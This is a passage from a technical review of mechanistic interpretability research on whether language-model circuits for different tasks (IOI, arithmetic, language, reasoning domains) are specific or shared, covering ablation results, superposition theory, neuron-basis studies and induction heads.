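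The RelP results support this reading. In the Gemma 2 2B base model, RelP includes only about 4 to 11 of the 26 MLP blocks in each circuit, and the specificity gap is 13.1 points, compared with 13.7 in the instruction-tuned version. In the Llama and Qwen models, where RelP circuits usually contain more than half of the blocks, the gap is between −1.0 and 1.1 points. The average gap of 5.4 points is therefore not typical of either group of models.

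The necessity score of 0.56 is also less reliable because the comparison behind it requires enough components outside the circuit. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of outside components that has the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. If a circuit contains most of the MLP blocks, too few remain to form that set.

None of this applies directly to Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, because ablating its heads would leave all the MLP blocks running. The effect on other tasks could be much smaller.

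### Two exceptions, addition and IOI

Even circuits that overlap heavily have some components they don't share. Li and Subramani divided each pair of component circuits into a shared core and the components exclusive to each circuit, then ablated each of the three sets separately. They included only components that appeared on every prompt. Removing the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task's circuit generally harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more.

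For addition, though, removing the exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. So a set of whole components can be fairly specific, at least once the shared core is left out. However, the division is so strict that a component that mattered on every addition prompt and on 999 of the 1,000 prompts for another task would still count as exclusive to addition.

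IOI is an exception at the level of neurons. Ablating the neurons that recur across IOI prompts left the model's accuracy unchanged, so IOI contributes nothing to the large average gap. A further experiment suggests that this is because the components that matter vary from prompt to prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. But ablating the most important features for each individual prompt lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, which made that name at least 160,000 times less likely.

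Li and Subramani conclude that the features that recur across prompts encode the sentence template, while the features that select the answer vary. That makes sense for a task whose answer can be any name. A name mover head can copy "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on the next, but the features or neurons involved may differ. A researcher who keeps only the components that recur would find the head but miss those features.

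Features otherwise behaved much like neurons. Their average specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components in the same model. Reuse averaged 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% for components. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. A larger dictionary did not increase reuse on any of the three tasks tested. One weakness is that the features leave 6% to 53% of the variance in the model's activity unexplained, depending on the layer, and ablating features left that remainder untouched.

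Removing a task-specific circuit can also harm other tasks. On addition, the colour task and the two ARC tasks, removing another task's neurons or features eliminated 26–31% of the model's accuracy. Removing the task's own neurons or features eliminated all of the accuracy on addition and 55–72% on the other three.

### Different methods, different circuits

Li and Subramani also compared the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task in the same model. At the component level, these overlapped by only 0.23, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. You can therefore predict more about a circuit's contents from the method that produced it than from its task.

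Campbell and Fiske designed their matrix to expose this problem. Besides the inequality that Mechanistic Validity adopts, they wanted two measures of one trait by different methods to agree better than measures of two traits by the same method. The component circuits fail this second test. Mechanistic Validity's inequality remains untested on these circuits, since testing it would require comparing the EAP-IG circuit for one task with the RelP circuit for another.

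The two methods tend to select different components. EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models are 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks, while RelP circuits have many more heads and lie later in the network. The methods also estimate somewhat different effects. RelP takes its slope on the corrupted prompt and so approximates denoising, while EAP-IG averages slopes between the corrupted and clean prompts. Low agreement between them therefore doesn't show that either circuit is wrong. But if two tasks share most of their EAP-IG components, that alone doesn't show that the model handles the tasks in similar ways.

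Neuron circuits do better on this comparison. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlap by 0.16, while one method's circuits for different tasks barely overlap. The only large exception is the pair of ARC tasks, which are halves of one exam and whose circuits overlap by 0.35 to 0.56. Circuits for other tasks share a small number of neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit shares an average of 25 neurons with another task's circuit, compared with about nine expected by chance.

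### Formal and functional language

A second group of studies tests whether broad abilities are separate in models, as they seem to be in the human brain. Some cognitive scientists distinguish formal linguistic competence (grammar and the forms and meanings of words) from functional competence (what people do with language, such as reasoning and recalling facts). People can lose much of their formal competence while keeping much of their functional competence.

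Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025; journal version 2026), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for the same division in five models of two to eight billion parameters. The five formal tasks included subject-verb agreement and forming plurals of invented words, and the five functional tasks included IOI, greater-than and naming a country's capital. For each task they added edges in order of importance until the circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.85. The circuits were small, from 0.71% of the model's edges for subject-verb agreement to 3.00% for a task about the colours of listed objects.

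Hanna and colleagues found little sign that models have a single region for formal language. If they did, circuits for formal tasks would overlap heavily with one another and little with other circuits. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional task. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. IOI, the colour task and a task about which object is in which box had an average overlap of 0.27.

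These figures are low but not negligible. Two random circuits that each keep 2% of the edges would overlap by 0.01, and Hanna and colleagues calculate that nearly all the overlaps are significantly above chance. A difference in size between two circuits also limits their overlap. A circuit with 0.71% of the edges can overlap with one with 3.00% by at most 0.24, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one.

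Every circuit contained all of the model's MLP blocks, and most of the edges common to all the circuits ran from one MLP block to another. Hanna and colleagues call this an MLP backbone and suggest that it accounts for most of the overlap. Their check gives this only limited support, because excluding the shared network cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. The exclusion must also have covered more than the edges common to every circuit, because if those edges made up half of each circuit, every pair would have overlapped by at least a third, well above the median of 0.11.

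They then ran each circuit on the other tasks, and this time the formal and functional tasks separated. Median cross-task faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction, when a circuit for one type of task was run on the other type. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own group. The grouping was clearer when they built circuits from whole components, or from single coordinates of the components' outputs, than from edges.

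The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every edge equally, while faithfulness depends on how much each edge contributes. Two circuits may share only a few edges that happen to be the most important, or share many but not one that the second task requires. Hanna and colleagues also note a weakness of faithfulness: a circuit can score highly because it happens to leave out units that work against the right answer.

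Even the higher medians are low in absolute terms. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task and 0.11 on another has an R of 7.7, well above C3's pass mark of 2. By the faithfulness version of C3, a typical circuit in these experiments is specific to its task, even compared with another task of the same kind. This can be true alongside the near-zero gaps that Li and Subramani found by ablation. Suppose the circuits for tasks A and B share the MLP backbone and little else. Circuit A alone cannot do task B, because it lacks B's other edges. But removing circuit A also removes the backbone, so the model fails at task B too. Circuit A would therefore pass C3 and fail I3, the ablation version of the criterion.

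### Language and arithmetic

Comparing broad groups of tasks doesn't show whether circuits differ because the tasks need different abilities or just because the prompts look different. Arithmetic is useful for separating these explanations because a researcher can write the same sum in digits or words, or ask for something other than its answer. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) did this in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, using five models of about two to eight billion parameters. They identified circuits with EAP-IG and, in their main experiments, kept the top 2.5% of edges.

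The circuits for calculating in digits and calculating in words were similar, as were the circuits for converting digits into words and words into digits. The circuits for calculating an expression and spelling out the same expression were less similar. Overlap therefore depended more on the task than on the vocabulary.

The scores for Qwen3-8B form a real matrix like the invented one in the previous section, but they measure faithfulness instead of damage. Each row is a circuit, and each column is a task the circuits were run on.

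| Circuit for | Calculation | Spelling out | Subject-verb agreement | Pronoun gender | Category words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pronoun gender | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Category words | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

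(In the last task, the model completes phrases such as "roses, and other" with "flower".)

Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic circuits are largely separate, which is a fair description of what the calculation circuit can do but less so of what the language circuits can do. The calculation circuit is useless for the three language tasks, but the language circuits recover 0.23 to 0.29 on calculation, compared with 0.60 for the calculation circuit itself. T, the transfer measure from Mechanistic Validity, is therefore 0.38 to 0.48 from language to calculation and less than 0.1 from calculation to language. The other Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B show broadly the same asymmetry, while Gemma 2 2B does not.

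Circuits for the language tasks also do not consistently work on one another's tasks. The subject-verb circuit scores 0.48 on pronoun gender, but the category-word circuit scores only 0.07 on subject-verb agreement and 0.08 on pronoun gender.

The hardest test used two tasks with a similar structure. In one, the model had to say which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In the other, it had to find the head word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. Each task's circuit did poorly on the other task, even though linguists have long compared the nested structure of sentences with that of formulas, and a circuit for nesting in general might do both. In Qwen3-8B, the arithmetic parsing circuit scored 0.14 on sentences, against 0.69 for the sentence circuit. On arithmetic, the sentence circuit scored 0.18, against 0.57 for the arithmetic circuit.

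Some of the transfer between tasks came from how the answers were scored. The main experiments scored only the first token, so when the answer was "2 * 5", the model only had to rank "2" above the alternatives. Several language circuits scored about 0.3 on arithmetic parsing this way, and most of them scored lower when Kisako and colleagues scored the whole answer.

Measured overlap also depends on circuit size. With 2.5% of the edges, the spelling circuit reaches 0.98 on its own task but the calculation circuit reaches only 0.60, so the same number of edges is more than enough for spelling and too few for calculation. The spelling circuit scores 0.48 on calculation, a T of 0.8, which is the threshold at which Mechanistic Validity would describe a strong shared mechanism. Kisako and colleagues then built the smallest circuit for each task with a faithfulness above 0.85. The spelling circuits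 became much worse at other tasks, probably because they had lost edges that spelling didn't need. The separation between language and arithmetic remained, as it did when the researchers kept the top 5% of edges.

They also caution that two circuits can share very few edges and still depend on the same parts, if those edges are important to both tasks.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested many more tasks on much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted 46 tasks into four domains that neuroscientists associate with different brain networks. For each task, they kept the 0.1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the right answer, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

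The average overlap was 0.129 between two tasks in the same domain and 0.030 between tasks in different domains. Random selections would have an overlap of 0.0005, so even tasks from different domains share about sixty times as many neurons as expected by chance. When Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by overlap alone, the clusters nearly matched the four domains.

They then tested the neurons by ablation. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on another task, and replaced those neurons' activations with their values on an altered version of the prompt that had a different answer. Averaged over all pairs, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. (A table in the supplement, with separate results for each model, gives averages of 23.5 and 2.7.) The domains differ a good deal:

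| Domain | Tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning is not statistically significant. The headline figure of 25.9 is also weighted heavily toward formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points.

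Many tasks within a domain are very similar. Eight of the formal tasks come in pairs that differ only in whether the problem is written in digits or words, and three of the eight language tasks test agreement between a determiner and a noun ("this hat", "these hats"). Such tasks would probably share neurons even if the domain as a whole had no shared mechanism. Still, the clustering suggests that less similar tasks, such as arithmetic and code, also share neurons.

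Tasks in one domain also tend to share vocabulary, which alone might produce the pattern. To check this, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, which represents the meanings of the words but can't do the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. The finer divisions therefore seem to depend on a model's ability to do the tasks.

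### What reconciles the results

The overlaps are hard to compare directly, because the researchers kept such different shares of their models.

| Comparison | Share of units kept | Overlap | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, six tasks | 10% | 0.56 | 0.053 |
| Edges, formal and functional tasks | about 2% | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| Neurons, tasks in the same domain | 0.1% | 0.129 | 0.0005 |
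| Neurons, tasks in different domains | 0.1% | 0.030 | 0.0005 |

The first two results are both about 11 times the chance level, even though they sound like opposites. Multiples of chance are also an imperfect measure, because the largest possible multiple depends on circuit size. Overlap can't exceed 1, which is 19 times chance for circuits that keep 10% of the units and about 2,000 times chance for circuits that keep 0.1%.

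Unit size explains much of the contrast between components and neurons, partly because two tasks can use different neurons in the same MLP block. But changing the unit also changes how much of the model an experimenter removes. Ablating 23 of Gemma 2 2B's MLP blocks removes 88% of its MLP neurons, while an average neuron circuit contains about 1% of them. Nobody has yet compared components and neurons with the same amount of the model removed.

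When circuits consist only of neurons, so that unit size is constant, larger circuits are less specific. Han and colleagues varied the share of neurons they selected in Qwen2.5-32B. With the top 0.05%, accuracy fell 12.9 times as much on other tasks in the same domain as on tasks in other domains. With the top 5%, it fell only 2.6 times as much (43.0 points versus 16.6). Li and Subramani found the same trend in smaller models. Their neuron gap with EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when they kept the top 30% of neurons for each prompt instead of the top 10%. The highest-scoring neurons are the most specific, and each further batch includes more neurons that many tasks use.

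The ablation method changes the size of the effects much more than their direction. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the contrast between components and neurons held under mean ablation. Han and colleagues tried three methods on Qwen2.5-32B. For formal reasoning, replacing neurons with their values on an altered prompt lowered scores by 32.9 points within the domain and 2.7 outside it. Mean ablation lowered them by 8.0 and 0.6 points, and zero ablation by 6.2 and 0.7. The drop within the domain was always 9 to 13 times the drop outside it, but the difference between the two was about 30 points with the first method and 5 to 8 with the others. Specificity gaps in percentage points are therefore comparable across experiments only if the researchers used the same ablation, and a fixed threshold for them would make little sense.

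The breadth of the comparison matters just as much. Han and colleagues call a model modular when tasks in one domain share neurons that tasks in other domains do not use. This is specificity to a domain, and it requires that the neurons not be specific to a single task. Ablating the neurons for one language task lowers performance on the other language tasks by an average of 20.4 points, and on tasks outside language by 0.5 points. A researcher studying only subject-verb agreement might count the first drop as a failure of specificity, but against an arithmetic control the same neurons would look highly specific. The two versions of C3 require different controls, one related to the task and one unrelated, and on this evidence the choice could determine whether a mechanism counts as specific.

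## How can separate mechanisms occupy the same components?

Li and Subramani suggest superposition as one possible reason their neuron circuits were much more specific than their component circuits. A component outputs a vector, which can carry several signals at once, so two tasks may depend on the same component for different reasons.

### Two signals in one attention head

Each attention head in GPT-2 Small computes its output in 64 dimensions. Imagine a head that carries two signals. One is the position of the repeated name, which the model needs for IOI, and the other is whether the subject is singular or plural, which it needs for subject-verb agreement. The head writes the first signal along a direction u and the second along a direction v, both vectors of length 1, so its output is

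h = au + bv

where a and b are the strengths of the signals. Later components read a signal by taking the dot product of h with that signal's direction. If c is the cosine of the angle between u and v, the two readings are

u·h = a + cb

v·h = b + ca

If the directions are perpendicular, c is 0 and both readings are exact. Otherwise each reading includes a fraction of the other signal, which researchers call interference.

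A 64-dimensional space can hold only 64 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition uses these extra directions, which causes signals to interfere with each other. The cosine between two random directions in 64 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/8. If k other signals of equal strength are active, their contributions partly cancel, and the reading of one signal is off by about √k/8 of its strength. The error is about 13% with one other signal, 50% with 16, and 100% with 64. Superposition therefore works only if most signals are absent on most inputs.

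The imagined head has 64 dimensions and only two signals, so it could keep the signals perpendicular. Two mechanisms can therefore share a component without superposition. Superposition allows more mechanisms per component but introduces interference between them.

Suppose a researcher tests whether the head is specific to IOI by ablating it. This sets h to zero, which removes both readings. If nothing else in the model supplies the same information, both tasks lose their whole signal. The ratio of the losses is then 1, so the head fails the ablation version of the test.

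The researcher could instead remove only the part of the output that lies along u, which is called projecting out u:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

The agreement reading is then

v·h′ = (b + ca) − c(a + cb) = (1 − c²)b

On an agreement prompt with no repeated name, a is 0, so the reading drops from b to (1 − c²)b. Agreement loses a share c² of its signal, which is 1% when c is 0.1, while IOI loses all of its signal. The ratio of these losses is now 100, far above 3, the strictest pass mark in the Mechanistic Validity framework. Running the circuit alone gives the same contrast, because keeping the whole head preserves both signals, while keeping only the part along u preserves 1% of the agreement signal. The two mechanisms therefore pass the test when the unit is a direction, although they fail it when the unit is a head.

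For random directions, the expected loss is 1/64, or about 1.6%. If u is one of the coordinate axes, c is v's coordinate along it. The squares of v's 64 coordinates add up to 1, and because v is random they all have the same average, so c² averages 1/64. The ratio falls below 3 only if c is above 0.58, which means the directions are less than 55 degrees apart.

This advantage shrinks if a mechanism needs many directions. Removing r perpendicular directions erases an average of r/64 of a random signal, so removing a mechanism that fills 16 of the head's 64 dimensions erases about a quarter of such a signal.

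Swapping values, as in an IIA experiment, also disturbs the other task more than projecting out does. If copying the value along u from another prompt changes it by δ, the agreement reading changes by cδ. When δ is as large as the agreement signal and c is 0.1, the disturbance is 10% of the signal, compared with 1% for projecting out. In all of these cases, the task's score can change by more or less than the signal does, because later components are non-linear.

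### Shared neurons without superposition

Each neuron is a coordinate axis of an MLP block's activation space, but features can lie in other directions. In a block with two neurons, for example, two features might have the directions u = (0.71, 0.71) and v = (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. Zeroing either neuron halves both signals, so each neuron would fail a specificity test. The block has no superposition, though, because it has only two features in two dimensions and they are perpendicular. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* draws the same distinction between polysemanticity and superposition.

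In a larger block, the effect of ablating neurons on a feature depends on how widely the feature is spread across the block. If a signal lies along a unit vector u, zeroing a set of neurons removes a fraction of it equal to the sum of u's squared coordinates on those neurons. If 1% of the neurons account for half of u's squared length, ablating them halves the signal, while a signal in a random direction loses only 1% on average. A neuron circuit can therefore be specific even if no neuron in it represents only one feature.

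### How many circuits fit into one network

Carrying a signal is easier than computing with it. A mechanism needs weights, often in several layers, and the weights stay in place when the mechanism is idle. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, worked out how many small networks a single large network could run if they shared its neurons. Let each small network have m neurons per layer and a residual stream of width d, and let the large network have M neurons per layer and a stream of width D. If no two small networks shared a neuron, about M/m of them would fit. Bushnaq and Mendel's construction fits about

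MD / (kmd)

where k is the number of small networks in use on any one input, and the estimate leaves out logarithmic factors. Doubling both M and D doubles the first figure but quadruples the second, because capacity now grows with the number of weights.

In one construction, each small network gets its own random subspace of the large network's residual stream, and each of its neurons has several copies among the large network's neurons. Each neuron in the large network holds copies from many small networks and sometimes takes the wrong value, but the average over a small-network neuron's copies stays close to correct as long as few small networks are active at once.

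Part of the mathematics was wrong, because the noise grows too fast from layer to layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, repaired it with a different arrangement. They embed T circuits, each d neurons wide, in a network D neurons wide, with no residual stream. Each circuit neuron has S copies, and neurons from two different circuits share at most one. If z circuits are active at once, the typical error on an active circuit is about

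√((z − 1)d / D) in layer 1

√((l − 1)zTd² / D²) in each later layer l

The second formula contains T, the total number of circuits, including idle ones. Active circuits leak signal into the neurons of idle circuits, whose weights transform it and send it back as noise. The construction limits this noise with the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs. A neuron that serves only idle circuits stays at zero as long as the leak is small.

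Suppose the network is D = 10,000 neurons wide and each circuit is d = 10 neurons wide, with z = 5 circuits active. Without sharing neurons, 1,000 circuits would fit. With T = 2,000 circuits, the error is about 10% of the signal in layer 2 and 20% in layer 5, ignoring constant factors. With 20,000 circuits, these errors rise to about 32% and 63%. The worst-case error stays below the signal only if T is at most about D²/(z²d²), ignoring logarithmic factors. By contrast, the number of features a layer can merely store grows exponentially with its width.

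The result depends on several assumptions:

- Only a few circuits are active on any input (z must be far below D/d).
- An idle circuit stays idle when it receives a little noise.
- Different circuits have uncorrelated weights. Linsefors and Bushnaq say a more complicated construction could do without this, but errors from similar circuits can add up instead of cancelling.

Language tasks could easily violate the first and third of these, since one sentence calls for many abilities and some of them are alike.

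Linsefors and Bushnaq hand-coded such a network in *Rotations in Superposition*, and it held far fewer circuits than the formula might suggest. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle in each of six layers, but only when an on-off signal was on. With four neurons per circuit and 1,000 in the network, 250 circuits would fit without sharing, while (D/d)² is 62,500. Errors were already hard to control at about 500 circuits. A comment under the post puts the workable range at T(d/D)² below 0.004. For this network, that limit is 250 circuits, which would fit without superposition. At the same threshold, a network 10,000 neurons wide could hold 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as without sharing.

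Ablating a whole layer of such a network would stop every circuit. But if a researcher zeroed only the neurons that belong to circuit A, each neuron of circuit B would lose at most one of its S copies in that layer, and usually none. In the example with 10,000 neurons and five copies each, a given neuron of B has a 2.5% chance of losing a copy, which would lower its reading by a fifth. So circuits in superposition can still pass a specificity test at the level of neurons, provided each circuit uses only a small share of them. Linsefors expects circuits to use a small share in any such network with several layers, because every neuron that lets a circuit's signal through also lets noise through.

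The evidence from trained toy models is mixed. Linsefors trained toy models with a single computational layer. Their circuits settled on small sets of neurons when she added noise to the inputs, to imitate the noise a deeper layer would receive, but not without it. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a toy model of a problem about logical ANDs, whereas theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights. Another toy model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. According to *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, the advantage came from an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training labels and disappeared without it.

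### Do language models mix mechanisms in their neurons?

For several years, many interpretability researchers assumed that separate mechanisms occupy the same components. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split the MLP activations of a one-layer model into more features than it had neurons, because they believed the layer was probably using superposition. They also rated how interpretable the neurons were, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. More recent work on larger models has found neurons that are much easier to interpret.

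Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work was wrong to compare learned features with the coordinates of an MLP block's output, after the block has projected its neurons back into the residual stream. Those coordinates are arbitrary, but the neurons are not, because the block applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from output coordinates. With RelP as the scoring method, about 200 neurons (counting the same neuron at two token positions twice) were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the model's performance. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller than those built from neurons.

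If agreement had depended only slightly on each of the model's many neurons, no set of 200 could have done this. But Arora and colleagues' agreement experiments don't show what else those 200 neurons do.

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, has studied that question one neuron at a time. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers had misread the classic examples of superposition. Each neuron has two poles, its positive and negative activations. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. On this account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started by detecting one thing and added others connected to it. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Cammarata presents the essay as a working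 hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be and still be included.

Ablating a neuron removes both of its poles, so a neuron with one job per pole can still show two jobs in a specificity test. A single job can also be useful for many tasks.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The paper also traces what drives each neuron and what uses its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

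The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted the neurons that each of 23 open models needed per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These neurons matter for predicting ordinary text, and any one task may use only a small part of them. Still, if two tasks each used a random 21.5% of a model's neurons, their overlap (shared neurons as a fraction of those used by either task) would be 0.12 by chance alone.

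In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence that neurons don't often mix concepts on a single input, but a specificity test compares different inputs. A neuron could contribute one concept on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts and another on agreement prompts, so that ablating it would harm performance on both tasks.

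One of their examples fails in a different way. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if we judge it by the topics that activate it, but its output is the same for both facts. A task about software and a task about the Bible could both depend on it, and no finer unit would separate them, because both need the same word.

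Superposition is more plausible in the residual stream than in MLP neurons, because the stream is narrower than the MLP layers and has to carry everything passed between layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe how features that write to and read from a crowded stream can appear strongly connected even if they are never active together. Anyone reading circuits from the weights may then see a link between two mechanisms when neither affects the other on real text.

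On balance, the recent work suggests that superposition in MLP neurons is much less common than researchers thought in 2023. Superposition is therefore a weaker excuse for a neuron circuit that fails a specificity test. This finding matters less for attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which are large enough to carry separate signals whether or not superposition is common.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

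Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that take the weights themselves as the unit. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and look for pieces such that, on any given input, the model needs only a few of them. The simplest kind of piece, called rank-1, reads one direction and writes one direction. If x is the input to the imagined head's output matrix, the matrix could be the sum of two such pieces:

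W = upᵀ + vqᵀ

The first piece reads the strength of the IOI signal along p (a = p·x) and writes it along u. The second reads b, the strength of the agreement signal, along q and writes it along v. Deleting the first piece leaves an output of bv, so the agreement reading is exactly b. Projecting out u removed a share c² of the agreement signal, but deleting the piece removes none of it, however close u and v are. Deletion also stops the IOI signal from interfering with the agreement reading. So a piece of the weights is a better unit for a specificity test than a direction in the activations, if the decomposition has found the right pieces.

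Decompositions so far have found fewer pieces than the theory allows. In *Rotations in Superposition*, Bushnaq reports that in early decompositions of models such as GPT-2 Small, a layer rarely has more rank-1 pieces than neurons. Linsefors reports that VPD, a more recent method published by Goodfire, also finds fewer active pieces than neurons in MLP layers. If these counts are right, the layers perform no more independent computations than they have neurons, and far fewer than the square of that number. But a method that wrongly merged two mechanisms into one piece would also give a low count. Even a correct count doesn't show how many neurons each piece spans or how many tasks use it.

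Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest that models may need fewer independent circuits than one would expect from their abilities. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so a model could use the same neurons to produce that answer.

### Which failures superposition explains

Separate signals in one component can explain why a circuit of heads or MLP blocks fails a specificity test while a finer circuit passes. Li and Subramani's results partly fit this explanation, since two tasks can both need an MLP block while mostly using different neurons inside it. The explanation requires only that the mechanisms share a component, whereas superposition is needed to explain failures in which there are more mechanisms than dimensions and the mechanisms interfere with each other.

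The size of the effect helps test this explanation. Suppose that projecting out the IOI direction removed half of the agreement signal. Interference alone could do this only if c were 0.71, with the two directions 45 degrees apart, but superposition relies on directions that are nearly perpendicular. More likely, agreement uses the IOI direction itself, or the researcher has estimated that direction badly and included part of the agreement signal.

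Random packing also cannot explain why, in Han and colleagues' results, the neurons for tasks in the same domain overlapped about four times as much as those for tasks in different domains. If a model assigned neurons to tasks at random, all the overlaps would have been near chance. A model might place related features close together without reusing any computation, but it might also do the same computation for related tasks, as the "John" neuron does for its two facts.

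A researcher whose circuit fails the test of task specificity can always suggest that a finer unit would have passed. To support that, the researcher has to find the separate directions or pieces and show that removing those used for one task leaves the other intact. The unit can also become too fine to be useful. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits, for example, covered very little of what the model used on a typical prompt.

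## Do different tasks use the same subroutine?

Two tasks may depend on the same unit because it carries a separate signal for each, because it does something nearly every task needs, or because both tasks use the same subroutine, such as copying a selected word. Overlap between the tasks' circuits is compatible with all three explanations, so researchers also have to find out what the unit does in each task. The best evidence comes from changing the unit's activation in one task and correctly predicting the result from what it does in the other.

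### Induction heads

The standard early example of a reused subroutine is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. Suppose "Ada Quill" appears early in a text, and the latest word is "Ada" again. A previous-token head has recorded, at the position of "Quill", that the word before it was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head uses that record to attend to "Quill" and raises its logit. The rule works whatever the words mean, so researchers can find induction heads by running a model on a random sequence of tokens repeated twice.

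In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, uses some of the same induction heads in several tasks. In IOI, they help detect the repeated name. In greater-than prompts such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", they attend from the final "17" to "32", the number that followed "17" earlier. The heads only retrieve the number that the answer must exceed, and later MLP blocks do most of the comparison. The heads follow the same rule in both tasks, but it contributes to the answer differently.

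### Names and colours

Merullo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether tasks also share larger, multi-step structures. They point out that if a model handled every task in its own way, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

They compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. One of their IOI prompts begins "Then, Matthew and Robert had a lot of fun at the school" and ends with "Robert gave a ring to". The answer is "Matthew". A Colored Objects prompt contains one solved example, followed by a list of objects ("a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter") and the question "What color is the pencil?" In both tasks, the model must pick one word from several candidates in the prompt.

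They worked backwards from the logits, as Wang and colleagues had done, and found circuits of 29 heads for IOI and 28 for Colored Objects. The circuits share 25 of the 32 heads that appear in either one, a Jaccard overlap of 0.78. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random circuits of these sizes would have an overlap of about 0.04. The comparison covered only heads, so MLP blocks can't have inflated the figure.

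| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | Duplicate token and induction heads respond to the second "Robert" | Largely the same heads respond to the second "pencil" |
| Steer the copying | Inhibition heads signal that "Robert" is the name to ignore | Content gatherer heads signal that "pencil" is the object to look for |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy "Matthew" | Largely the same heads copy "blue" |

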